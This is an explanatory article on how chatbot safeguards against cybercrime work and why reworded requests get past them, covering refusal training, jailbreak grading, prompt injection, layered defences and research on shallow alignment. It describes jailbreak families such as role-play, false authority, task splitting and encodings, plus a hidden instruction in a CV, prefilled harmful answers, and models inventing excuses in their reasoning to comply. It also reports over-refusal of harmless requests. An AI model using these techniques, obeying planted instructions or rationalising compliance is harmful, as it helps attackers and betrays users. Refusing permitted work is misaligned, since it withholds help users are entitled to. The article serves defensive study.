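# Chatbot safeguards against cybercrime: why reworded requests get past them, and how developers defend and test their models

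## What the safeguards are meant to stop, and what counts as getting past them

Chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT can write software, find faults in it and explain how computer systems work. People who defend networks use these abilities every day, and people who break into them want the same help. Developers therefore build safeguards, which are measures inside or around a model that stop or limit harmful use. The best known is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Users can sometimes get around it by reframing a request, which means changing its wording or the setting in which it is presented. Developers have responded by strengthening the training and adding more safeguards around the model. They also pay people to attack their products before criminals do.

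### How a chatbot learns to answer and to refuse

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that developers train in stages. During pretraining, they train the model on an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal numbers to make it better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. The model can then continue almost any kind of text, including text about how computer attacks work, but it does not yet behave like an assistant.

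That behaviour comes from further training, in which developers show the model good answers and reward it for producing more like them. Models also learn to refuse requests at this stage. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026, the company trained Astra to decline cybersecurity requests that its policies disallow, including by practising against prompts designed to defeat those refusals. Astra also learned, by trial and reward, to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which OpenAI says helps its models follow the rules. This training need not remove what the model learned in pretraining, so a model that refuses to explain something may well still have the knowledge.

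An agent is the same kind of model with tools attached. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it, the result goes back to the model as text, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. An agent can therefore break into a computer itself, while a chatbot can only describe the steps for a user to carry out. Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* (2025) added a section on attacks against computers and networks, and the company gave the rapid progress of agents as its reason.

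In one test, OpenAI staff asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used web browser. They gave it the source code, standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents. Experts supervised for safety but could not contribute ideas. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and adapted it to the official release in another 12 hours. OpenAI therefore grades an agent's actions as well as its final reply when checking whether it behaves safely.

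### What developers withhold and what they allow

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers from accessing a system, or looking for or exploiting its weaknesses, without the owner's permission. It also forbids them from creating or distributing malware (harmful software), such as ransomware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Extortion and phishing (deceiving people through messages or websites) fall under a separate ban on fraud. The policy allows security research on systems the researcher owns or has permission to test.

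Software that reads a prompt cannot directly check whether the user has authorisation, so the automated safeguards work from lists of activities. For Claude Fable 5, which it released to the general public in June 2026, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited, two grades of dual use (useful to both defenders and attackers), and benign. The prohibited category includes ransomware, programs that wipe data, sabotage of power or water systems, and the transfer of stolen data to an attacker's machines. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of these techniques, but it blocks them because it judges that attackers stand to gain far more from them.

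The most benign uses are writing secure code, fixing known flaws, searching system logs for signs of an intrusion, and teaching, which extends to questions about historical vulnerabilities. The line between acceptable and harmful help can be fine. For example, Anthropic wants Claude to help an analyst take malware apart to see how it works, but not to help anyone debug malware.

OpenAI plans its safeguards around the worst outcomes, and the system card names three: a self-spreading attack on a widely used system, disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that causes billions in losses. OpenAI also wants Astra to help defenders understand unfamiliar code and write patches for it, so a model that refused everything to do with hacking would not meet the company's own standard.

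### Jailbreaks, minor and universal

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, though developers differ somewhat on which safeguards they mean. OpenAI's system card defines jailbreaks as prompts that aim to get around refusal training. Its main jailbreak scores come from testing the model without the finished product's other protections, although separate rounds of attacks tested the whole system. Anthropic uses the word for bypassing safeguards in general. A prompt can therefore count as a successful jailbreak in a laboratory test and still be blocked in the public product, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which safeguards were switched on.

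Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts jailbreaks into three grades by how much they unlock. The company uses classifiers, separate AI systems that judge whether a request or an answer is harmful and can block it. Anthropic sets these to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through, and calls this band of requests the safety margin. A minor jailbreak, the lowest grade, gets only requests in this margin past the classifiers. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific kind of dangerous help.

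A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. OpenAI's definition stresses that the technique works on many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each. In an earlier description of its safeguards, Anthropic also set a standard for the quality of the answers, and was most concerned about techniques that extract detailed and accurate information on most questions in a domain. A technique that works on every request but yields only vague answers would not meet that standard. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type, and Anthropic says complete resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible. Both companies aim to make jailbreaks slow and expensive to find.

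A dispute in June 2026 showed how much can depend on these definitions. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return until July 1. In the meantime, the company ran the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had produced only responses that fell within the safety margin.

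This account comes from a company with a strong interest in the answer. Still, the comparison with weaker models is the right kind of evidence because it helps show uplift, which is how much more an attacker can do with the model than with the tools already available. It doesn't show whether someone more persistent could have taken the same technique further. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more innocent coding requests.

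The company relied on a similar test when a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have obtained sensitive information from Fable 5, including on cybersecurity and explosives, and posted screenshots as proof. A spokesperson told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful assistance. Pliny also released the model's alleged system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Anthropic does not treat such leaks as a security matter and publishes its system prompts itself.

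When jailbreaks are judged by uplift, the same jailbreak can get different ratings at different times. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. On the company's draft severity scale, a jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell at that time would rate as serious, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Uplift is a sensible measure of danger but a poor measure of whether a safeguard worked, because the safeguard failed equally in both cases.

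### The broad families of creative prompting

Most wording tricks used against chatbots fall into a few families, several of which appear in *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking*, an overview by the security company Qualysec. Fiction and role-play put the request in a story or give the model a character who is supposedly exempt from the usual rules. Claimed professional authority provides a respectable reason for asking, such as research or security testing. Gradual escalation starts with harmless questions and approaches the harmful one over many turns. Task splitting breaks the request into steps that each look acceptable, and OpenAI warns that a user can spread those steps over several sessions, accounts and products. Unusual languages or encodings make the request look unlike the prose people normally use for it.

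Honest users do most of these things too. Novelists write about hackers, and people who say they test security for a living are often telling the truth.

### Prompt injection

In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, but in the most troubling form of prompt injection the user is the victim. Someone else hides instructions in a document or web page, and the model follows them when it reads the text. David C gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and one candidate has hidden an instruction in a CV for the model to approve it. The recruiter asked for nothing improper and may never notice what happened.

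David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database can keep commands and data strictly apart. A language model has no such division, so it receives the recruiter's request and the candidate's CV as a single run of tokens, from which it predicts the next one. He concludes that developers may never fully fix the problem, and advises them to limit what the surrounding system can do. This advice matters most for agents, where the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

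Training can still reduce the risk considerably. In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra withstood 99.79% of these hidden attacks, up from 96.23% for the previous model. About two in a thousand still succeeded, which is a small risk for one document but more worrying for an agent that reads thousands of web pages.

Usage of the term "prompt injection" varies. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, applies it to any attack that exploits the joining of untrusted text to a prompt from a more trusted party, such as an application's designer. OpenAI similarly speaks of "direct" prompt injection when users themselves try to override a developer's instructions, which comes close to jailbreaking. An attacker may also use a jailbreak to get past a developer's instructions against prompt injection, as IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* points out.

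### The layers a request meets

Because each safeguard is imperfect, developers use several that an attacker must get past, an approach known as defence in depth. The first safeguard is usually at the account level. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two products are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, but organisations must apply for Mythos. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, security professionals who prove their identity and describe their work can use certain models with looser restrictions. The program has three tiers, all of which prohibit some activities, including extortion and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

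An input classifier then examines the request before the model answers. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 in July 2026, it sent any request the classifiers blocked to an older, less capable model and notified the user.

If the request gets through, the model may still refuse it because of its training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra had a refusal rate of 91.5% on the company's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI also sets stricter limits for accounts it considers higher risk, so the same model can answer the same request differently depending on the account.

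An output classifier checks what the model writes. It can catch a harmful request that looked harmless, since a harmful answer may be easier to recognise than a well-disguised question. Some systems check the request and the answer together.

The last layer is review after the event, in which automated systems, and sometimes people, look for patterns across many conversations. This is where a task that someone has split into innocent-looking pieces is most likely to be detected. Anthropic may then warn users, limit their access or close their accounts, though it notes that a blocked request does not necessarily mean anyone broke the rules. Review can prevent further offences, but it comes too late to stop help the model has already given.

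Layered safeguards protect better when the layers fail on different prompts. If a single reframing gets past both the classifiers and the model's refusals, several layers may protect little better than one. For its biology safeguards, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers, so that a prompt that defeats one is less likely to defeat the other.

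## How models are taught to refuse, and why the lesson does not carry over to reworded requests

In refusal training, developers use examples and rewards to make a pretrained model likely to refuse some requests and answer the rest in full. Each example is a specific request in specific words.

### Examples, ratings and rewards

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers pair requests with the answers they want and adjust the model until it tends to produce those answers. Harmful requests get a short refusal, typically an apology, and harmless ones get a helpful answer. The harmless examples are necessary because a model trained only on refusals would learn to refuse everything. To study this process, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) built a small version of it in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to write answers to 5,000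 illegal requests and 30,000 ordinary ones.

In the second stage, people pick the better of two answers to the same request, or another AI model does this by applying written principles. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a separate program that predicts how a rater would score a new answer.

The third stage is reinforcement learning. The chatbot answers many more requests, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI used to treat each request at this stage as either safe or unsafe, and train its models to answer the safe ones fully and refuse the unsafe ones outright.

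Developers write a safety policy and use it to decide which answers are good. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) notes that older methods train the model only on the resulting labels, so it has to infer the policy from examples. The model also gets no information about who sent a request or what that person did with the answer.

Many different rules can fit the examples used to teach a model to refuse. The model could learn to refuse requests for help with crime, or it could learn to refuse requests that resemble the harmful ones in its training data. Both rules lead to the same refusals until somebody rewords a harmful request so that it no longer resembles those examples.

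### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why rewording works. The first, which they called competing objectives, is that a chatbot learns to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and these aims usually agree but an attacker can write a prompt in which they conflict. For example, the attacker can add instructions that look harmless but leave no natural room for a refusal. The model has also learned not to refuse harmless instructions. Once it has begun an answer, it is much more likely to continue than to reverse abruptly, and refusal training acts mainly on the first few words, as Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observed in *Beyond Surface Alignment*.

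The conflict is partly built into the mathematics. In the method on which OpenAI based GPT-4, training tries to maximise a quantity of roughly this form:

score = reward from ratings − β × drift from the base model + γ × success at predicting ordinary text

Developers choose the numbers β and γ. The extra terms keep the model from losing its general abilities while it is trained to get high ratings. They also mean that a gain in safety must outweigh any loss it causes elsewhere in the formula, however large the model is.

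The other reason is mismatched generalisation: a model's abilities reach further than its safety training. Pretraining covers a vast range of languages, formats and codes, while safety training covers a much smaller set of requests, mostly in ordinary prose. The model can therefore understand and act on some prompts that it has never learned to refuse. The clearest example is text in an unusual encoding.

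To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues tried 30 ways of presenting harmful requests to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, including the unaltered request as a control. They used 32 requests from the companies' own red-team exercises, which the developers had already used to improve safety, and labelled the answers by hand. GPT-4 complied with 3% of the unaltered requests and Claude with none. Combinations of simple methods worked best, and the highest success rates were 94% on GPT-4 and 84% on Claude. For each of the 32 requests, at least one method worked on each model. The researchers then tested the three best methods on 317 requests they had not looked at while designing their attacks. At least one of the three worked for 96% of these requests on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude.

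An answer counted as a success if it was on topic, whether or not it was accurate. The figures therefore show how often refusal failed, but are weak evidence of how much the answers would help a cybercriminal.

In a control test, the researchers kept the layout of one competing-objectives prompt but reversed its instructions. GPT-4 and Claude then gave no harmful answers, so the original prompt had worked because of the conflict rather than the odd format. Encoded requests gave evidence for the mismatch. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand them and so gave no harmful answers, whereas GPT-4 could read them and sometimes complied. Claude refused every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, and even refused a harmless question in the same role-play setting. It remained vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

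Wei and colleagues argued from this that larger models alone would not solve the problem and that safety mechanisms need to be as capable as the model they protect. For instance, a filter cannot spot a harmful request written in a code it cannot read.

The models in this study are now more than three years old, and developers have since trained newer ones against many jailbreaks, so the study's success rates no longer describe current products. Its explanation has lasted better, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treated the two failure modes as a prominent hypothesis, though it added that researchers poorly understood why safeguards fail against particular attacks. Wei and colleagues had acknowledged that they could confirm their ideas only indirectly, because the companies kept the models and training data private.

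### Safety knowledge that the model does not apply

Wang and colleagues could look more closely because they did the training themselves, on open versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They wanted to know whether the model couldn't understand reworded requests or had relevant knowledge from pretraining that it failed to use. The conference version of their paper is titled *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025).

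They first took one answer to each request, always choosing the most probable next token. Then they added some randomness, sampled many answers to each request and kept the best. A separate AI model judged whether the answers were harmful. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against the 8-billion-parameter model, and results for their proposed remedy, a version trained to reason before answering.

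| Type of request | Refusal training, one answer | Refusal training, best of 64 | Reasoning training, one answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain illegal requests | 3.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Publicly shared jailbreaks | 45.5% | 5% | 4% |
| Cipher prompts | 58% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Historical framing | 50% | 20% | 17% |
| Persuasive appeals | 92% | 32% | 44% |

Refusal training worked only on the kind of request it covered. Yet the model usually produced at least one safe answer in 64 attempts. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had enough knowledge about safety, but that training on bare refusals did not bring it out consistently.

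That reading is reasonable, but a test that picks the best of 64 answers is easy to pass. If a model refuses a request only 5% of the time, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one refusal in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. An occasional refusal could therefore come from chance as well as from knowledge. By the same calculation, an attacker who makes 64 attempts against a model that refuses 95% of the time has about a 96% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

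Adding more examples of the same kind did not reliably help. The researchers compared their full dataset with one containing only 800 illegal and 2,500 ordinary requests. With the full set, the smaller model's failure rate fell from 7.5% to 3.5% on plain illegal requests and from 66% to 50% on those with historical framing. But it rose from 31.5% to 45.5% on publicly shared jailbreaks, from 50% to 58% on cipher prompts, and from 84% to 92% on persuasive appeals. The full set had twelve times as many ordinary requests but only six times as many illegal ones, so stronger training in helpfulness may explain some of the rise.

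Model size had mixed effects too. The 70-billion-parameter model did far worse than the smaller one on cipher prompts, at 94.5%, but better on persuasive appeals, at 72%. The cipher result supports the argument that extra ability can create new weaknesses.

To explain the pattern, Wang and colleagues borrow an inequality from the theory of how learning transfers to new conditions:

error on new requests ≤ error on training requests + distance between the two + λ

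The distance measures how differently the model represents the two groups of requests internally, and λ is an error that remains regardless of training. More refusal examples reduce the error on training requests but may not reduce the distance. The researchers found that, in the model's internal activity, plainly worded illegal requests were separate from harmless ones, but reworded requests were mixed in with the harmless ones. The inequality sets only an upper limit, so it can't prove what caused the failures, but it is consistent with what they found.

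### Reasoning about a written policy

If the trouble is that a model has to guess the policy from examples, developers can give it the policy. OpenAI announced such a method, deliberative alignment, in December 2024 and used it for its o-series of reasoning models. Training has four steps:

1. Developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. They show it requests together with the relevant part of the safety policy, and it writes out its reasoning and an answer. A second model, which also has the policy, filters out poor results.
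3. They remove the policy from the prompt and train the model to produce the same reasoning and answer from the request alone. The model therefore has to learn what the policy contains as well as how to apply it.
4. They continue with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that can consult the policy.

People write the policy but do not have to write the example answers, so developers can produce training data in large quantities.

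In an example from OpenAI, a user wrote to its o1 model in a simple cipher, asking how to take payments that the police could not trace. In its reasoning, o1 decoded the message, noted that the user was trying to trick it, went through the relevant policy and refused. Its ability to read the cipher also let it check the request, which mismatched generalisation had prevented in GPT-4.

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found that o1 was better both at refusing jailbreaks and at answering harmless questions that sound dangerous. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the policy training, since o1 was also a newer model with stronger reasoning. Such a model needs time and computing power to reason before it answers, and OpenAI warned in its safety report on o1 that greater intelligence brings its own risks.

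Wang and colleagues tested a similar remedy, and their comparison is cleaner because the starting model and the illegal requests stayed the same. They had GPT-4o write reasoned refusals under guidelines that told it to think in several steps, reflect on them and score their safety. They kept only the responses that followed the guidelines and ended in refusal, then removed the guidelines and trained the starting model on what was left. As the table shows, the resulting model complied with none of the cipher prompts but still complied with 44% of the persuasive appeals. Its average score on coding, mathematics and tool-use tests was slightly higher than that of the refusal-trained model.

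They also ran an automated attack in which another AI model keeps rewording a request. It succeeded 96% of the time against the smaller refusal-trained model and 68% of the time against the reasoning model. Most successes relied on invented roles or scenarios, so the researchers added a guideline about this to the prompt. The attack's success rate then fell to 14% against the reasoning model but stayed at 96% against the refusal-trained model. It seems that only the reasoning model could use a rule stated in words. However, the 14% figure makes that model look safer than it is, because the researchers wrote the rule after seeing how the attack worked.

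A model's answer does not always follow from its reasoning. An early version of Wang and colleagues' model gave its own draft a safety score of zero and then supplied the harmful answer anyway. They fixed this by training the model to add a final step that takes the score into account.

*Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) describes the current approach as training on examples of safe reasoning, then rewarding answers that comply with policy. This training does not fully remove a model's earlier behavior. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) used large reasoning models to teach small ones, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. The small models learned to reason about safety but sometimes still gave harmful answers. In many of these cases, more than half of eight sampled answers to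 the same request were safe. The unsafe answers also left the model in an internal state closer to that of the original model, before its safety training.

Pathmanathan and Huang turned this into a defence that generates eight answers and picks the one whose internal state is least like the original model's. It reduced successful attacks by an average of 28% to 35% on three tests. It also lowered scores in mathematics and general knowledge by about 8% and 11%, and generating eight answers takes more computing power.

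### Judging the answer instead of the request

Even a model that has learned the policy has trouble when the policy depends on the user's intent. Yuan and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3, a model trained with deliberative alignment, about the circuit for igniting a pyrotechnic charge remotely. It answered in full when the question read like an engineering problem, but refused when a request for the same information sounded more suspicious. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* adds that such dual-use questions are especially common in biology and cybersecurity.

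The company's response was a method called safe completions, which it introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. It moves the safety judgement from the request to the answer. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a limited answer that leaves out the dangerous details, and a refusal that explains itself and offers alternatives. During reinforcement learning, one score measures the answer's safety, s, and another its helpfulness, h, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

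r = h × s

Suppose a detailed attack plan scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A safe overview that scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 1 for safety earns 0.5. A bare refusal is safe but earns little because it is barely helpful. The helpfulness score includes useful alternatives, so the model can still earn a reward when it has to withhold what the user asked for.

OpenAI changed its policy on criminal activity to match. The test used to be whether a user was seeking instructions for wrongdoing, and it is now whether the answer would make harmful action materially easier. For example, a user who asks how car thieves work can get a broad overview of well-known methods. But if a user openly states a plan to cause harm, the model should refuse to give even general information that it could give to someone else. Hiding that plan can therefore still change the answer, but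 it should no longer get the user the dangerous details.

To test safe completions, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, more than half of them about illegal activity. Safe completions improved safety on dual-use requests and roughly maintained it on the rest. However, the version trained with them did slightly worse on openly malicious requests for help with illegal acts, the category that includes cybercrime. The researchers think these additional failures were mostly minor.

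People who had not seen OpenAI's policy also compared the two versions on requests about illegal behaviour. They rated 90% of the new version's answers as safe, and 87% of the refusal-trained version's. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of cases and the refusal-trained version more helpful in 30%.

GPT-5 scored 9 percentage points higher than o3 in safety on dual-use requests and 10 points higher on malicious ones, although the two products differed in many other ways. GPT-5's unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful. In a separate test on biology, graders rated 14.7% of them as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

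These tests used prompts from ordinary ChatGPT traffic, so they measure everyday misuse better than attacks by a determined person who keeps trying new wordings. GPT-5 can also be less helpful to honest users. When asked the engineering version of the pyrotechnics question, it withheld the figures and suggested safety standards and manufacturers' data instead, so somebody preparing a legitimate firework display would have found o3 more useful.

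Other researchers have moved in the same direction while still having models refuse. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for instance, describes a method that doesn't change which requests a model refuses, but steers its refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

### Reasoning that ends in compliance

Deliberative alignment depends on the model using its reasoning to check a request, but training in reasoning can also weaken refusal. In *Self-Jailbreaking* (ICLR 2026), Yong and Bach tested models that other groups had trained further in reasoning, using harmless material such as mathematics, science and code. They sent the models 313 plainly harmful requests, without any jailbreak. The original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, compared with 60% to 95% after the reasoning training.

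In a substantial share of these failures, the model made up an excuse in its written reasoning that the user had not offered. When asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one model first noted that this was a serious crime. It then suggested that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, and gave a plan. Attackers use the same pretext when they reframe a request.

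The models could still recognize harmful requests. In more than 85% of cases with such an excuse, the reasoning correctly identified the request as harmful or illegal. In a separate test, three of the models only had to label requests as safe or unsafe, and they were right 95% to 99% of the time. The models also did not learn the excuses directly from the training data. For one family of models, that data consisted of only 1,000 science questions and puzzles, and Yong and Bach found none of the most common excuses in it.

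They then tested whether the excuses had any effect. Whenever the model wrote an excuse, they stopped it and had it rewrite the sentence until the excuse was gone. They compared how the original and rewritten sentences affected two measures of the model's internal activity, one linked to compliance and the other to recognising harm. The original sentences raised the compliance measure by an average of 3.1 points and lowered the harm measure by 2.9. The rewritten sentences barely changed either measure.

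Yong and Bach largely reversed the damage with a small addition. They took 50 examples from a public collection of 1,000 worked examples of safety reasoning, each based on AI companies' usage policies. They added these to the 1,000 reasoning examples in the training data and retrained one of the models from its original version. The retrained model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its ability in mathematics and science. About 37% of its safe responses still contained an excuse in the reasoning, but the model refused anyway. Yong and Bach caution that they worked mainly in English and that the excuses explain only some of the failures.

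Safety reasoning data has been less successful in harder tests. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained four open reasoning models on the same public collection, this time using all 1,000 examples. They tested the models on 2,500 harmful prompts, chosen for their difficulty, and 2,885 harmless ones. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, compliance with harmful prompts fell from 87% to 41%, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 6% to 45.5%. In OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, refusals of harmless prompts fell from 45% to 15%, but compliance with harmful ones rose from 26.5% to 72%. The researchers also tried five other training methods, and none consistently improved both measures.

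The reasoning a model writes before it answers probably often has little influence on whether it refuses. A simple statistical test of the model's internal state at the very start of its reasoning could predict whether it would refuse, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%. Once the model had written a fifth of its reasoning, new continuations from that point nearly always ended the same way. Switching the reasoning off left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts.

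This fits part of what Yong and Bach saw. In the model they examined most closely, the compliance measure was already high at the end of the user's request, before the model had produced any reasoning. Some of the excuses may therefore justify compliance that was already likely, although the rewriting experiment suggests that they also make it more likely.

Ri and colleagues studied fairly small open models, the largest with about 20 billion parameters, so the strongest commercial models may make better use of their reasoning. Even in these small models, a shift in the written reasoning towards refusal or compliance occasionally changed the outcome, almost always in the same direction. The researchers suggest that future training could reward reasoning that affects the outcome, instead of text that merely sounds careful.

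## Where refusal sits inside the model, and why it is easily lost

A chatbot writes its answer one token at a time. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, the software picks one, and the model repeats the calculation with that token added to the text. The opening therefore influences everything after it, so it is a weakness that refusal training acts mainly on the first few words.

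### How deep the training goes

To find out where training has changed a model, researchers compare it with the pretrained version from which it came. They give both versions the same request and the same beginning of an answer, then compare the probabilities for the next token. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p / q)

Here p is a token's probability in the trained model and q is its probability in the pretrained one. The result is zero when both models give every token the same probability, and it grows as the trained model gives more probability to tokens that were unlikely in the pretrained model.

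Suppose a model chooses between only two tokens at each step, with invented probabilities. At the start of an answer to a harmful request, the pretrained model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.1 and "Sure" 0.9, and safety training reverses them. The KL divergence of the trained model from the pretrained one is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76. Twenty tokens into a harmful answer, the choice is between "then" and "next". The pretrained model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the trained model 0.65 and 0.35. The divergence there is only about 0.005, so in this example training changed the first choice far more than the later one.

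Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found this pattern in versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma with about 7 billion parameters. They measured the divergence at each position in harmful answers to 330 harmful requests and found that it was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. They called the problem shallow safety alignment, where "alignment" means making a model behave as its developers intend.

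In a second experiment, the pretrained Llama 2, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its answers with "I cannot", the figure fell to 16.4%, and starting them with a longer apology lowered it to 2.1%. Pretraining had already taught the model how refusals usually continue, so safety training could make it look safe just by making such openings more likely.

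The reverse also held. The safety-trained Llama 2 gave no harmful answers to the plain requests, but when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, it carried on harmfully in 42.1% of cases. In an ordinary chat window, users cannot write the start of the model's answer, so this figure shows how little resistance there is after the opening and not how often a real user would succeed. Rewording a request can have a similar effect, however, if it makes the usual refusal less likely. The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

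P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

If the two factors are 0.001 and 0.9, the model gives fewer than one harmful answer in a thousand and passes most safety tests. If a new wording raises the first factor to 0.5, the model gives harmful answers 45% of the time. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, also connect shallow alignment with disguised requests. They intervened in models' internal workings and concluded that models often refuse without any deeper reasoning about why a request is harmful.

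### Why training concentrates on the opening

The training data partly explains this. People who write example answers do not naturally begin with harmful instructions and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening. Qi and colleagues point out that it therefore gets almost no training in recovering from one.

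Thong Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, look instead at how training adjusts a model. For each token in an example, training calculates a gradient, which gives how much and in which direction to change each parameter to make that token more likely. They argue that early positions get stronger gradients because early tokens depend on less preceding text, so the signal passes through fewer steps, and because they influence every token after them. With weaker gradients, later positions keep more of the pretrained model's preferences. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start of an answer to about 0.5 within twenty tokens. That decline fits their account but would also fit other explanations.

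Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, offers one such alternative, with a proof. Imagine that training scores each complete answer for harm. At any point in an answer, the expected harm is the average score over all the ways in which the model might finish. Young shows that a position contributes to training only if the choice of token there changes the expected harm. Consider a model whose answers are always harmless after "Sorry" and always harmful after "Sure". The first token settles the matter, so no later token can change the expected harm and training has nothing to correct after that. Where harm is only mostly settled, the signal is weak:

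(signal at a position)² ≤ variance in expected harm at that position × F

F is a limit on how strongly the model's probabilities respond to changes in its parameters.

If an answer turns harmful only near the end, Young's theory predicts a strong training signal there, while Bach and colleagues would still expect a weak one. The two accounts also suggest different remedies. If Young is right, more data and longer training won't deepen alignment unless developers change what they reward, for example by penalising a model that fails to recover from a bad start. However, Young's proof assumes a fixed and known measure of harm, and it covers only a single answer, not a whole conversation. Young also warns that deeper alignment moves the model further from its pretrained state, which may reduce its fluency or knowledge.

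### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues had already tried a remedy of this kind. They took 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained Llama 2 to refuse immediately. The other half, they started the response with 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained the model to break off and refuse. They also mixed in ordinary requests, paired with the model's own earlier answers, to keep it useful. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded before and after this training.

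| Test | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Answer already begun, 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Answer already begun, 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Answer already begun, 160 harmful tokens | 47.9% | 6.7% |
| Automated search for text that defeats refusal | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Many samples under varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Requests disguised as computer code | 82.5% | 53.5% |

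The remedy lowered the model's score on a general test of helpfulness only slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5, and barely changed its results in knowledge, mathematics and coding. But it worked best on the problem it was designed to solve. More than half of the requests disguised as code still succeeded, perhaps because a model that does not treat the disguised text as harmful will not stop partway through its answer.

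Protection also depended on how far into the answer the training reached. When the researchers used at most 5 harmful tokens in training, attacks with 40 tokens still succeeded 41.8% of the time. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 that had received recovery training. With 500 harmful tokens in place, it refused between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests, while the ordinary version almost never refused. The refusal rate of a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, fell below 25% after 100 tokens. They concluded that deeper training only moves the point of failure further into the answer.

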